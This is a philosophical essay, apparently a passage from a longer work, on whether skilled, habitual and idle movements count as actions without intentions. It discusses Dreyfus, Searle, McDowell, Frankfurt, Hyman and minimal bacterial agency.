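It is harder to say whether skill could also begin an action without an intention. The experiments can't settle this, because the participants in every one received instructions, and H.M. needed them repeated each time. The evidence would have to come from skilled people who act without any instruction, plan or standing aim to do so, just because the situation seemed to call for it.

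## Skilled action without a goal in mind

The Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that people act skillfully without a goal in mind for much of the day. A driver slows for a bend, a tennis player reaches for a wide ball, and someone leaving a room shapes her hand to fit the doorknob. They do so without deliberating and, in Dreyfus's view, without needing to represent what they are trying to achieve. He called this fluent, skilled response to a situation "absorbed coping". He took the idea mainly from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a leading figure in phenomenology, which describes experience as people live through it.

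### Learning to take a bend

*Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes five stages by which an adult learns a skill from an instructor. A novice driver follows rules about things anyone could recognise, such as a rule to shift to second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner has heard enough engines to follow looser advice, such as shifting down when the motor sounds as if it is straining. She has to learn that sound by hearing it a few times, because no description could replace the experience.

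At the third stage, competence, the driver notices more than she can handle and has to choose what matters. On a curved off-ramp, she considers her speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in. If she concludes that she is going too fast, she has to choose whether to ease off the accelerator, take her foot off it completely or brake. Nobody can give her a rule for every bend, so she feels responsible for the result. She is relieved if she gets through the bend safely and shaken if the car begins to skid. Dreyfus thinks she needs this emotional involvement to improve, because her successes and failures then strengthen some responses and weaken others.

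A proficient driver feels at once that she is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to work out what to do. An expert's foot simply comes off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount. According to Dreyfus, the expert has learned to distinguish a huge number of situations, each of which calls for its own response. He cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position. The expert driver's learning shows in how the road looks to her, rather than in a stock of memories that she compares with it.

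Much of this is plausible to anyone who drives, but Dreyfus's evidence for the last stage is uneven. *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996) describes an experiment that he and his brother ran with Julio Kaplan, a former international junior chess champion. Kaplan had to add up numbers that arrived about once a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He more than held his own, and Dreyfus thought Kaplan had played strategically without time to form plans.

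Kaplan is only one player, and Dreyfus doesn't report how well he played without the sums. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later used a chess program to check hundreds of games by 23 grandmasters and found that they made more and bigger blunders in rapid games than in slow ones. So grandmasters can play very well with little time to think, but they play better with more time.

The pilots in the same paper are a better example. Air Force instructors taught beginners a rule for the order in which to scan the instruments, and believed they followed it themselves. Psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in simulated flight and found that they weren't following that rule, or apparently any other. The instructors could hardly have been aiming for an order they didn't know about, though they were presumably still trying to keep the plane in the air.

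### The tennis swing and the soap bubble

Merleau-Ponty observed that people looking at a painting in a gallery move without thinking to the distance from which they can best see both the whole and its parts. He thought that people and higher animals always tend towards this sort of "maximal grip" on their situation. When something isn't quite right, they feel a tension and move in whatever way reduces it.

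Dreyfus uses a tennis swing as an example of skilled action without a goal in mind. A beginner makes an effort to watch the ball and keep her racket perpendicular to the court. An expert absorbed in the game feels her arm go up as if drawn into position, and the racket takes an angle she may not be aware of. Her stroke completes a pattern, or gestalt, made up of the court, her running opponent and the oncoming ball. She can sense whether she is getting closer to a good stroke, but she could not have said in advance exactly what it would be.

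Merleau-Ponty compared the player to a soap bubble to explain how someone can get closer to something without representing it. The bubble starts as a misshapen film, and each bit of soap responds only to the forces acting on it. The film becomes a sphere even though nothing in it represents a sphere.

In the children's game of "hot" and "cold", however, somebody has to know where the hidden object is. Dreyfus needed a mechanism that could guide the player without this knowledge, and he found one in neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on how animals learn. We can picture every possible state of a brain area as a point on a hilly landscape, whose height is the energy of that state. The brain area's state tends to move downhill, like a ball. The bottom of a valley is called an attractor, because states anywhere in the valley tend towards it.

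A player's past successes and failures have shaped her landscape. When she sees the ball coming, the brain area that controls her movements starts somewhere on a slope and produces movements that take it further down. Because only the slope at its current position matters at any moment, the direction of improvement is always available, and the area can reach the lowest point without anything having picked out that point in advance.

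This shows only that absorbed coping could work this way. Freeman's model was about perception, and in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition* Dreyfus presents the tennis player's landscape as a hypothetical extension of it. He also says there that his account covers only coping in flow and best fits basic skills for getting around. Conversation can be absorbing too, but people don't seem to converse to reduce a tension.

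### From no rules to no purpose

Dreyfus's argument can be put in four steps:

1. Experts do not consult rules.
2. The optimum they approach is not something they could represent.
3. A system can move towards an optimum without representing it.
4. So skilled action can be purposive without the agent entertaining a purpose.

Ryle would have agreed with step 1, but a person who follows no rules can still have a goal. Step 3 is true of soap films, but they have no purposes, so a film that bursts has not failed at anything. A player who hits the ball into the net has failed. Something must make her movement purposive, and the obvious candidate is that she is trying to return the ball.

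Step 2 is the doubtful one. Dreyfus says he can't represent how to turn his racket because he doesn't know what he does when he returns the ball. The typists likewise couldn't say where the letters were, and psychologists explain such cases with motor representations that the person can't report. Dreyfus argues that the attractor involves no unconscious representation, because nobody could be conscious of what it embodies. His conclusion follows only if unconscious representations must be able to become conscious, which most psychologists would deny.

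He allows that an attractor is a representation "in the very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action on that basis. It is hard to say how weak that sense is. The landscape a player developed on clay can mislead her into bad strokes on grass. It is harder to settle whether the landscape also *stands for* a good stroke, as a representation must, and the answer may depend on how psychologists end up using the word "representation".

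Even if a tennis player can't represent the exact angle of the racket, she can represent a simpler goal, such as hitting the ball deep into the other court. People can aim at a good stroke without knowing how a perfect one would feel.

### Searle's reply

John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, argued with him about this for years. *The Phenomenological Illusion* (Searle 2005) accuses phenomenologists of assuming that if something doesn't show up in experience, it isn't real. Searle compares getting up and walking to the door without thinking about it with doing the same thing while concentrating on it. The two feel different, but in both cases he is trying to get to the door, and he succeeds only if his intention causes the movements that take him there.

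Dreyfus claimed that an absorbed player has only "conditions of improvement". She can do better or worse, but she has no represented goal that she either achieves or misses. Searle answered that a person can succeed or fail at improving, so conditions of improvement are *conditions of satisfaction*, his general term for what would make a belief true or fulfil a desire or intention. He called anything with such conditions a representation.

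Searle is right if every case of success or failure counts as a representation, but that definition doesn't settle his dispute with Dreyfus. Dreyfus accepts that a player's strokes can succeed or fail. He was asking whether some state of the player stands for the result and guides her towards it.

Kelly (2005), in *Closing the Gap*, also finds a conflict within Searle's views. Searle holds that unconscious mental states must in principle be accessible to consciousness, yet he also says that some of the conditions of satisfaction that make up their content can't be consciously experienced. Kelly discusses perception, where he suggests separating what a state represents from what else must be true for it to count as a perception. The same distinction would seem to work for action. A movement may have to come from an intention to count as an action, but the person may not have to represent it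 as coming from one.

Dreyfus concedes that an action succeeds by making the world fit "what we would want if we thought about it". That defines success by the person's desires. As with Carruthers's tennis player, a defender of the standard account can say that she already wants to win the point and just isn't thinking about it.

### The electrode and the power to stop

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield could make a conscious patient's hand move by applying an electrode to the patient's brain. Patients said that Penfield had moved their hand and that they hadn't. Searle thought that a person can tell moving her arm from having it moved only because, when she moves it, she experiences her intention as causing the movement. On this view, an expert who feels her arm being drawn upwards would seem to be in the same position as Penfield's patients.

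Dreyfus replies that there are two ways of being passive. The patient is compelled to move, while the player *lets* the situation on the court move her. He proposes that when someone is in flow, her movements are actions if:

- she can stop what she is doing if she wills to; and
- the situation, as she experiences it, draws the movement out of her.

In one way, the power to stop doesn't bring back the will that Dreyfus was trying to do without. Harry Frankfurt gave the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he does nothing, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready to step in. The tennis player could likewise be in control of her arm without willing each movement.

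But the player's power to stop is useful only because she would use it when carrying on no longer suited her aims. She would let the ball go by if she saw it was going out, because she wants the point. She would pull up if a child ran onto the court, because she doesn't want to hurt anyone. So Dreyfus may have removed the will from the immediate causes of the stroke, but he still needs it, and the desires it serves, to explain why the stroke is under her control.

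The two conditions may also count too many things as actions. Someone who sees another person yawn often feels a yawn being drawn out of her, and she can usually stifle it, but few people would call yawning an action in the full sense. Dreyfus could reply that yawning isn't a skill and that he was discussing only skilled activity in flow. In that case, skill makes the movement an action, and the two conditions don't explain how.

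Dreyfus's second condition requires the player to *experience* the situation as drawing her movements out, but he isn't consistent about whether she experiences anything. Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, collects Dreyfus's statements. Dreyfus compares absorbed coping to an airport radio beacon that gives a signal only when the plane strays off course, so a pilot on the right path experiences nothing. He also likens Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers, but elsewhere he writes of a felt pull to act. Zahavi asks how there can be a phenomenology of something completely unconscious. Without the felt pull, Dreyfus's second condition is never met.

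Dreyfus rejects the view that people act because the world offers opportunities and their desires give them reasons to take them. He thinks people are moved instead by attraction, repulsion and the tension of a situation that isn't quite right. But a felt tension that moves someone towards one thing rather than another is very like an urge, so it would be a desire in the broad sense, though perhaps one that doesn't represent a goal. If this is right, Dreyfus has an argument that people can act without a goal in mind, but he hasn't shown that anyone acts without a desire.

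### Experts and iron filings

If the situation draws an expert's movements out of her, she can seem like an iron filing near a magnet. Gehrman and Schwenkler raise this worry in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence* and try to answer it on Dreyfus's behalf. On Monday, a well-rested driver takes her usual route to work with her eyes on the road. She changes gear smoothly and judges the yellow lights well. On Tuesday, she is tired and arguing with her spouse by voice message. She grinds the gears, brakes hard to avoid running a red light, and realises when she arrives at work that she had an appointment across town.

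Gehrman and Schwenkler say the Monday drive is expert coping and the Tuesday drive isn't. The driver is absorbed on both days, but on Tuesday she is absorbed in the argument. They think she and an observant passenger could both tell the difference, so Dreyfus can distinguish skilled action from autopilot without positing an intention in the driver's mind.

They describe two very different drives, but they say that on Monday the driver is coping "under a number of descriptions", including changing gear and driving to work. Driving to work is a goal, and Tuesday's mistake is a mistake only because she was supposed to be somewhere else. Their defence works best if she has a destination in mind, in whatever way people do while watching the road.

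In *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen*, Masís summarises Dreyfus's own answer to the worry that skilled coping without a goal is no different from the mechanical behaviour of iron filings. Unlike the filings' behaviour, skilled coping is a way of being aware, adapts to circumstances by drawing on long experience, and gives way to deliberate attention when things become difficult. This is a good answer to the worry, but a defender of goals would accept all of it.

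### McDowell and the frisbee

In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell argued that perception already involves concepts, before people make any judgement. Dreyfus (2006), in *Overcoming the myth of the mental*, objected that philosophers like McDowell describe the higher levels of knowledge and ignore the basic skills that people share with animals and infants.

McDowell replied that Dreyfus had confused using concepts with standing back and reflecting. A woman who catches a frisbee while crossing a park doesn't stop to consider reasons or separately decide how to move her fingers. But she knows that she is catching a frisbee, and could say so if asked. A dog may catch it just as neatly but can't say anything. For McDowell, the catch itself involves the woman's ability to understand what she does and give reasons for it.

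In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) admits that he had misread McDowell. Cheng notes in *Self, Action, and Passivity* that Dreyfus had originally contrasted coping with detached rule-following, but now contrasted it with subjectivity. He now claims that a fully absorbed person has no sense of an "I" who is acting. He quotes Jean-Paul Sartre's description of running after a streetcar, in which there is only the streetcar to catch and Sartre has "disappeared". McDowell thinks that the capacity for self-awareness must be operating even then. Dreyfus sees no argument for this, since people have many capacities that they aren't using at a given moment.

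Gehrman and Schwenkler quote a comparison of Kelly's that supports Dreyfus. A child may think the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he looks. Similarly, people who find an intention whenever they pay attention to what they are doing may wrongly conclude that it was there all along.

The comparison with switching on a light fits some cases better than others. The woman can say that she is catching a frisbee without looking at her hands to work it out, which suggests that she already knew it. She probably couldn't say how far she had turned her wrist, and if she attended to her wrist to find out, she might well create that awareness rather than discover it. The basketball player Larry Bird is a harder case for McDowell. Bird said that he had often passed the ball and not realised it until a moment later. Even so, he presumably knew that he was playing basketball and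 which team he was playing for.

Sartre's runner still has a goal, catching the streetcar, even if he has lost all sense of himself. This suggests that a person can lose self-awareness and still act with a purpose, although Dreyfus seems to assume that losing the first means losing the second.

By the end, Dreyfus and McDowell disagree less than they seem to. Dreyfus grants that when someone eats dinner or goes for a walk, there is always an "I" planning and starting "the overall action". He denies only that she experiences herself as performing the smaller movements that contribute to it. McDowell doesn't think she decides on those movements one by one either. Part of their remaining disagreement is about how reason relates to skill. Ward, in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, distinguishes views that add reason as a separate layer on top of bodily skill from views on which reason changes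 the skill. Dreyfus holds the first kind of view and McDowell the second.

### The second baseman who couldn't throw

Chuck Knoblauch, an award-winning second baseman, lost the ability to make the short, easy throw to first base while playing for the New York Yankees. He could still make difficult plays when he had to throw in a hurry, but the team eventually moved him to the outfield. Dreyfus concluded that Knoblauch failed on easy balls because they gave him time to step back and think about the throw.

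McDowell traced Knoblauch's problem more specifically to how he treated the movements of his arm. A skilled fielder throws the ball to first base without having to direct each movement. Knoblauch had begun to treat each one as a separate thing he had to do in order to make the throw. On McDowell's view, knowing that he was throwing to first base, and why, had never interfered with his throwing.

Dreyfus came to accept this explanation of Knoblauch. He still thought that ordinary self-monitoring also spoils performance, and that even noticing things are going well can break the flow. In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), he holds that people who monitor what they are doing drop to "at best competence", the third of his five stages.

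The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former professional ballet dancer, points out that Knoblauch never said thinking about his throws caused his errors. An easy play also gives a player time to fear another humiliating mistake. So the case fits Dreyfus's explanation and McDowell's, but anxiety could also explain it.

### What do experts pay attention to?

In 2002, the psychologists Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and their colleagues tested the effects of attention more directly by asking experienced golfers to putt under two conditions. In one, the golfers listened to a series of tones and spoke up when they heard a particular one. In the other, they paid attention to their swing and said "stop" when they finished following through. They putted more accurately while listening for the tones.

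The researchers also asked soccer players to dribble a ball around cones. Experienced players using their right foot did better while listening for a particular word than while keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. When they used their weaker left foot, they did better while keeping track of the foot, and so did novices. In another study, Beilock, Carr and Sarah Wierenga tested golfers with ordinary and oddly shaped putters. With an ordinary putter, experienced golfers did no worse when distracted by another task, and afterwards they remembered little about individual putts. With the odd one, the distraction made them worse and they remembered more.

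These results support part of what Dreyfus says. A well-practised movement seems to need little attention, and attending to its details can spoil it. People go back to paying attention to the details when the movement becomes unfamiliar.

But the golfers who did worse had to announce the end of their swing, which golfers don't normally do. Montero and others object that this is itself a distraction, and that we can learn little from it about the kinds of attention experts choose for themselves. The putts were also short and repetitive, on an indoor surface, so the golfers had little to think about. Some of them counted as experienced because they had played for a high-school team for two years, which is well below professional level.

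Montero's own evidence comes from dancers. She describes thinking during a performance about how to respond to the music, and whispering "stretch-lift-whoosh" to herself to stay focused. She says a dancer on autopilot performs without spark. Experts' descriptions of their own minds aren't always reliable; some ball players, for example, wrongly think they watch the ball all the way. Dreyfus can't rely much on this objection, however, because he also draws on what experts say about their experience.

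Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain defend a position in between, which they call meshed control. They think practice makes the details of a movement automatic, which frees the expert to attend to more important things. A cricketer facing a fast bowler has no time to plan the path of his bat. But he may be trying to hit the ball through a particular gap between the fielders because of the state of the match, and that aim affects the shot he plays. They expect experts to use more deliberate control as conditions become harder, even when they are playing well. A 1998 study by Carolyn Prince and Eduardo Salas found something similar among pilots. The most experienced pilots analyzed their situation more than the less experienced ones did, and this helped them respond quickly to problems.

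In many experiments on attention, Gabriele Wulf and her colleagues have reported that people perform better when they concentrate on the effect they want, such as the motion of a golf club, than when they concentrate on their own arms. If so, keeping the right sort of goal in mind would help skilled people. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because a 2024 review by Brad McKay and colleagues found that selective publication could account for much of it.

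Meshed control seems the most likely account of difficult, changing activities such as cricket and flying. Dreyfus's description fits a short putt better. None of the experiments shows that anyone acted without a goal, since every golfer was trying to get the ball to the target, even if he was also listening to something.

### Catching a ball without predicting where it will land

Some philosophers and psychologists go further than Dreyfus and try to explain all skilled movement without representations. Many build on the ecological psychology of James Gibson, who held that animals directly perceive *affordances*, the opportunities for action that things offer them. For example, a chair affords sitting to an animal whose knees bend the right way.

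Their best example is catching a fly ball. A fielder can get to the right place without working out where the ball will come down, if he watches the ball and runs so that its image keeps rising at a steady rate. If the image speeds up, the ball is going over his head and he should move back, and if it slows down, he should move forward. In a 2009 virtual-reality experiment, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren made balls change course in mid-flight and found that fielders moved much as this method predicts. Stanley and Williamson's outfielder may therefore not need to know where the ball will land until he gets there.

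Other writers combine Gibson's psychology with the American philosopher John Dewey's theory of habit. They see a skilled performance as a sequence of habits that fit together, and think that an expert keeps these habits from becoming mechanical by paying conscious attention to what her surroundings allow her to do. They therefore agree with Montero that experts are attentive, and with Dreyfus that experts need no representations.

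The fielder's method explains in detail how someone can reach a goal without calculating where it is, but it doesn't explain why he is trying to catch the ball. A spectator behind him may see the ball rising in much the same way without trying to catch it.

Dreyfus distinguishes affordances from solicitations. A door affords going out whether or not anyone wants to leave, but it *solicits* only someone who is on her way out. Because solicitations depend on what a person is already doing, listing them is not enough to explain what she is doing.

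A tennis player may have entered a tournament in March, booked a hotel and worked on her backhand for weeks. Plans are the natural explanation of what she is doing, and Bratman's theory of intentions as plans fits it well. The tournament didn't yet exist, so it couldn't have prompted her movements. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that behaviour like this, which depends on things that are absent or merely possible, is the hardest to explain without representations.

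Dreyfus uses chess to answer the problem of long-term strategy. He argues that an expert who responds to each position in a way that has worked before will achieve what such moves achieved in the past, without having those objectives as goals now. This might explain how Kaplan could attack coherently while adding up numbers. It doesn't explain what happens when a player's aims change and the position doesn't. Suppose the tennis player is giving a lesson to a nervous ten-year-old. The ball comes over slowly, in the perfect place for the winner that years of practice have prepared her to hit. But her aim is now to teach, so she pats it gently back to the child's forehand.

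## Habits, idle movements and simple organisms: agency without intention

The tennis player patted the ball back gently because she intended to teach. Someone whose tongue moves around her mouth while she reads doesn't seem to intend anything by it, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar presumably can't intend anything. If they are acting too, something other than intention must distinguish what they do from a knee jerk or a heartbeat.

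In *Agency* (2026), Elisabeth Pacherie suggests that because philosophers treat human intentional action as the model case, they can easily say what simpler behaviour lacks but struggle to say what makes it agency. She looks instead for the minimal conditions that simple behaviour must meet to count as agency. Philosophers have proposed several, but so far each seems either too broad or too narrow.

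### The spider and the coasting car

Harry Frankfurt proposed in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that an action is a movement under the agent's guidance. He thought adding conditions on a movement's causes would never rule out cases like Davidson's climber, because whatever comes before an action could also come before a mere spasm.

Harry Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive if it adjusts to make up for forces that would otherwise throw it off course. He counts purposive movement as action only if the agent herself guides it. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen purposively, but this isn't her action because a mechanism in her eyes controls the change.

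Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill shows how little this guidance may involve. The driver touches nothing, but he guides the car because he is ready and able to step in. If he had fallen asleep at the top of the hill, the same causes would have set the car moving and it might have followed exactly the same path, but he would not have been guiding it.

The strongest example against requiring intention for agency is Frankfurt's comparison of two spiders. One walks along the ground, while a boy moves the other's legs with strings. Even if the legs move in the same pattern, only the first spider is walking, and we can see this without deciding whether spiders intend anything.

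Stephen Butterfill's *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises the obvious objection by asking whether we can be sure that spiders don't have intentions. Some jumping spiders scan the possible routes to their prey and then take a detour that hides it from view, which looks a little like carrying out a plan. But Frankfurt could have chosen a simpler animal, and he also held that we can tell the two spiders apart without first settling whether they have intentions. A critic might answer that we can tell them apart so easily only because we unknowingly assume that the walking spider is trying to get somewhere.

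A more serious difficulty is saying when guidance belongs to the agent. Mechanisms inside the spider control its walking, just as mechanisms inside the eye control the pupil. Frankfurt says that we can't identify the person with the mechanism in her eye. That is surely right, but the criterion was supposed to explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, several defenders of the standard account think it can explain guidance. On such a view, an intention starts a movement and then keeps correcting it. This works well for the driver, but it would require the spider to have an intention too.

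Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, sides with Frankfurt and argues that philosophers should stop trying to rescue the causal theory, because control is what identifies agency. But Di Nucci has also found a conflict between Frankfurt's account of guidance and Frankfurt's most famous example, from 1969, in which a man does something on his own while someone else stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Suppose the driver has a hidden instructor with a second set of controls, who would override any change of course. The driver steers down the hill as he likes, and the instructor never intervenes. He certainly seems to be driving, but he couldn't have changed course effectively, so by Frankfurt's test the car was not under his guidance. A defender could say that the power to intervene matters only when the driver is doing nothing, and that this driver is guiding the car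 by actually steering it.

### Tongues, feet and pens

In *The Will* (1980), Brian O'Shaughnessy used the term "sub-intentional" for acts that a person performs without intending them under any description. For example, a man absorbed in a book notices that his tongue is moving. He realizes that he has been moving it himself, and doesn't take the movement for a twitch. Until then he was unaware of moving it, and he had no reason to, so by Davidson's test he wasn't acting.

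Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, agrees that moving one's tongue is something one does, unlike the beating of one's heart. Several times a day he finds himself probing a gap in his teeth. He could also decide to probe it, but then the movement would no longer be part of an automatic routine. Idle movements are therefore awkward to study, since anyone who moves her tongue to see what it is like is performing a different kind of act.

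Helen Steward argued in 2009 that philosophers "over-mentalize" agency, citing how people jiggle their feet, fiddle with their rings and shift about in their chairs. A person may shift because she is uncomfortable, but it doesn't follow that she wanted to shift and believed it would help. In Steward's view, an animal that can move its own body doesn't need a separate mental state behind each movement.

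A defender of the standard account can credit someone who idly shifts position with a faint desire to shift, as with the woman drumming her fingers, or can deny that these movements are actions. But if someone asks a pen-clicker to stop, she can, and she may apologise, whereas it would make no sense to ask her to stop digesting her lunch. The ability to stop seems to be part of what makes the clicking her action, but it isn't enough, since people can also stifle a yawn, which isn't an action.

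Rigato (2019) thinks that agency comes in degrees, depending on how engaged the agent is in producing her behaviour, and that a theory of action has to fit what acting is like for the person doing it. On this view, it is less of a problem that idle tongue movements are hard to classify. But a scale based on experience doesn't help with spiders and bacteria, which can't describe their experience, if they have any.

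If O'Shaughnessy is right that the man's idle tongue movement is an action, a person can act without being aware of it under any description. The typists and tennis players at least knew that they were typing or playing. The example also shows action without desire only if we reject the claim that the man had a faint desire to move his tongue.

### Getting off the bus

Habits have more to do with a person's aims than idle movements do. Felletti (2023), in *Habitual Actions and Intentionality*, defines a habit as a disposition, acquired by repetition, to do a certain thing in a certain kind of situation without any strong urge to do it. Her examples include turning off the alarm in the morning, typing one's password and getting off the bus at the stop for work. By this definition, cycling to school every morning is a habit, but cycling in general isn't. Compulsively checking social media isn't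 a habit either, because a strong urge drives it. She classes nail-biting as sub-intentional, because it isn't tied to particular situations or to what the person once set out to do.

Bill Pollard and Di Nucci have argued that habitual acts belong to the agent even when no suitable belief or desire causes them. Pollard holds that citing the habit can be enough to explain the act, and that the act is the agent's own partly because she could have intervened to stop it. Felletti considers three arguments against the causal theory of action, based on what habitual action feels like, slips, and habits that conflict with a person's motives.

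The argument from experience is the weakest, because the standard account doesn't require desires to be conscious. People do get off the bus while planning their weekend, with no thought of getting off. Defenders of the account say that such a passenger has a standing intention to go to work, or a desire that she has even when it isn't on her mind, just as most people want to stay alive while thinking about something else. This reply is plausible, and it can be tested. If the passenger has such an intention, she should be annoyed when she misses her stop, and she should usually stay on the bus on her day off.

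Slips are harder to explain this way. Suppose a woman has recently moved house and, driving home with her mind on other things, turns left towards her old address. She still intends to get home, which would mean turning right. A causalist can say that the intention started the drive and an old routine then took over. That explains why she is driving, but not why she turns left. The turn is not a reflex, since she checks her mirror, signals and waits for a gap in the traffic. Some philosophers attribute unconscious attitudes to people in cases like this, but Di Nucci objects that often their only evidence for these attitudes is the act the attitudes are supposed to explain. The same problem arises with habits that people are trying to break, as when someone who has given up sugar stirs a spoonful into her tea.

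Felletti concludes that habitual acts are non-intentional but controlled. On this view, the causal theory can still serve as a theory of intentional action, but it does not cover all action.

Owens defends almost the opposite view of habits, that people can act from them intentionally and even by choice. Chris arrives at a beach in his swimming trunks and finds that nearly everyone is naked. He isn't embarrassed about his body and sees no benefit in staying dressed, but he thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on. In another example, Sarah rashly tells an author at a party that she has read his book, and he asks about a chapter she disliked. She thinks "I'm no liar" and admits to some reservations, though she can't see what good it will do. Owens takes habit to be a motive in its own right. Unlike the habit of probing a gap in one's teeth, these habits began with choices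 the person made for reasons.

His opponents are philosophers such as Joseph Raz, who hold that someone acts intentionally only if she sees some value in what she is doing. The argument has less force against Davidson, who never required the agent to think the act worth doing and counted social conventions among the pro-attitudes. We could test whether Chris has a pro-attitude towards staying dressed by asking whether he would mind if a wave carried off his trunks. If he wouldn't mind at all, he may have kept them on only out of habit.

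Repetition can't make a movement an action. Pavlov's dogs learned by repetition to salivate at a signal, but salivating isn't an action. Pollard and Felletti both add that the agent can control what she does from habit, so they also need to explain when control belongs to the agent.

### Systems working together

John Hyman tries to explain what makes a movement belong to the whole person without appealing to intention or the will. *On Action and Integration* (Bianchi, 2025) explains that his theory answers two questions that philosophers often treat as one. When acid burns someone's skin, something happens *to* her. When her bone marrow makes blood cells, something happens *in* her, and although she isn't the one making the cells, she isn't passive in the way she is with the acid.

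Hyman deals with the acid by defining action very broadly, as an agent causing a change. Cyanide acts in this sense when it poisons someone. He deals with the bone marrow by adding that a change is due to the human being as a whole only if it results from her cognitive and motor systems working together, as they do in walking but not in a heartbeat. He got the idea partly from spiders, whose senses and muscles work together when they spin webs and hunt.

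This view is attractive because it includes so much. Hyman lists ducking to avoid a blow, adjusting one's posture to keep one's balance, talking in one's sleep, verbal tics, and smiling or crying out with pleasure. We naturally say that the person did these things, but an account based on intention has to either exclude them or find an intention for each.

Bianchi's first objection is that people also act in their heads. Someone can work out a long sum or conclude that an argument fails without moving. There is evidence that the motor system contributes to a good deal of thinking. For example, people with Parkinson's disease are slow at imagining movements as well as at making them. But most of this research concerns thoughts about movement, and Bianchi doubts that it extends to thoughts about justice. It also makes sense to suppose that a completely paralysed patient could do sums.

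If Hyman dropped the motor system from the requirement in these cases, the theory would count too much as action. The brain's cognitive systems also bind colour and shape into the sight of a single object, and nobody thinks of that as something a person does. Bianchi finds the same fault in the original version. Fear of a snake involves both cognitive and motor processes as the body gets ready to fight or flee, yet the fear is something the snake causes in a person rather than something she does.

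To remedy this, Bianchi specifies how the systems must work together. Psychologists use the term *executive functions* for the processes that hold information in mind, suppress distractions and switch between tasks. When someone searches a garden for a robin, these processes keep the image of a robin active, direct her eyes and screen out irrelevant noises. Mental arithmetic also uses them, but binding colour to shape presumably doesn't.

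Bianchi's criterion handles sums and snakes better than Hyman's, but it has trouble with the examples that made Hyman's view attractive. A man talking in his sleep doesn't seem to be holding a task in mind or suppressing distractions. Many executive processes are unconscious, so some may be at work in the sleeper or in the man with the wandering tongue. If they aren't, the criterion excludes much of what Hyman wanted to include. Executive functions also keep behaviour directed at a goal, so Bianchi's criterion is closer to the standard account than Hyman's was.

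### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

None of this applies to an organism without a brain. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set out to define agency in a way that could include such organisms. They start from the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself according to a goal or norm, and they turn this into three conditions.

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a bottle fails this condition, because only the bottle holds it together.
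- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. A kitten fails when its mother warms it, because the mother is doing the work.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates this exchange according to a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from within her but answer to no norm.

The result is minimal agency, which requires no mental states. Asymmetry is the most difficult of the three conditions to define. It can't be a matter of who supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor is it easy to find in the course of events, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference with three equations, in which S is the state of the system and E the state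 of its environment:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

In the first two equations, system and environment are treated alike, and each changes in a way that depends on both. Q stands for all the conditions under which they interact, such as the solid ground under the diver's feet. In the third equation, the state of the system changes some of those conditions, p, for some period T. The diver's leg muscles take her off the ground and into free fall, and gravity then causes nearly all of her movement. Someone who slips off the edge never makes that change. On this account, an agent is a system that repeatedly changes the conditions of its own interaction with the world. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modelers can often choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as part of the state.

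*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes how the bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims. When its flagella, the whip-like threads that drive it, turn anticlockwise, it runs in a fairly straight line. When they briefly turn clockwise, it tumbles and ends up pointing in a more or less random direction. A chemical pathway in the cell compares the present concentration of an attractant with the recent one. If the concentration is rising, the cell keeps running, and otherwise it tumbles. In water that is sweeter on one side, it drifts towards the sugar without any representation of where the sugar is.

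The bacterium is an individual because its metabolism continually rebuilds the cell, including the membrane that separates it from the water. It meets the asymmetry condition because it changes its contact with the sugar by switching between running and tumbling, whereas a speck of dust drifts with the current. The norm comes from the bacterium's precarious condition. It has to take in food to go on existing, so swimming towards sugar can be a success or a failure for the bacterium itself, whatever an observer thinks. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) uses the same conditions to exclude a tornado, which holds itself together for a while but can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. Barandiaran adds that bacteria are a long way from having genuine intentions.

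Some bacterial swimming may not meet the normativity condition. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food and ignores others that it can. For decades most biologists concluded from this that the cell's sensors respond to the chemical itself and not to what the chemical does for the cell. If so, the swimming is rather like a reflex that evolution has made useful, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave it open whether useful reflexes are agency. The bacterium among their examples is one whose metabolism does affect how it swims.

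Some bacteria swim towards a chemical only if they can metabolise it. Egbert and colleagues report that *Azospirillum brasilense* ignores chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't metabolise. If researchers block its ability to metabolise one attractant, it stops swimming towards that one but still swims towards others. Later work found *E. coli* swimming towards glycerol, which Adler thought it ignored, and Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, cites evidence that *E. coli* uses metabolism-dependent and metabolism-independent mechanisms at the same time. So two bacteria might swim up the same gradient in the same way, and only one of them would clearly be an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this kind of result because they think we should judge agency by how a system is organised as well as by what it does.

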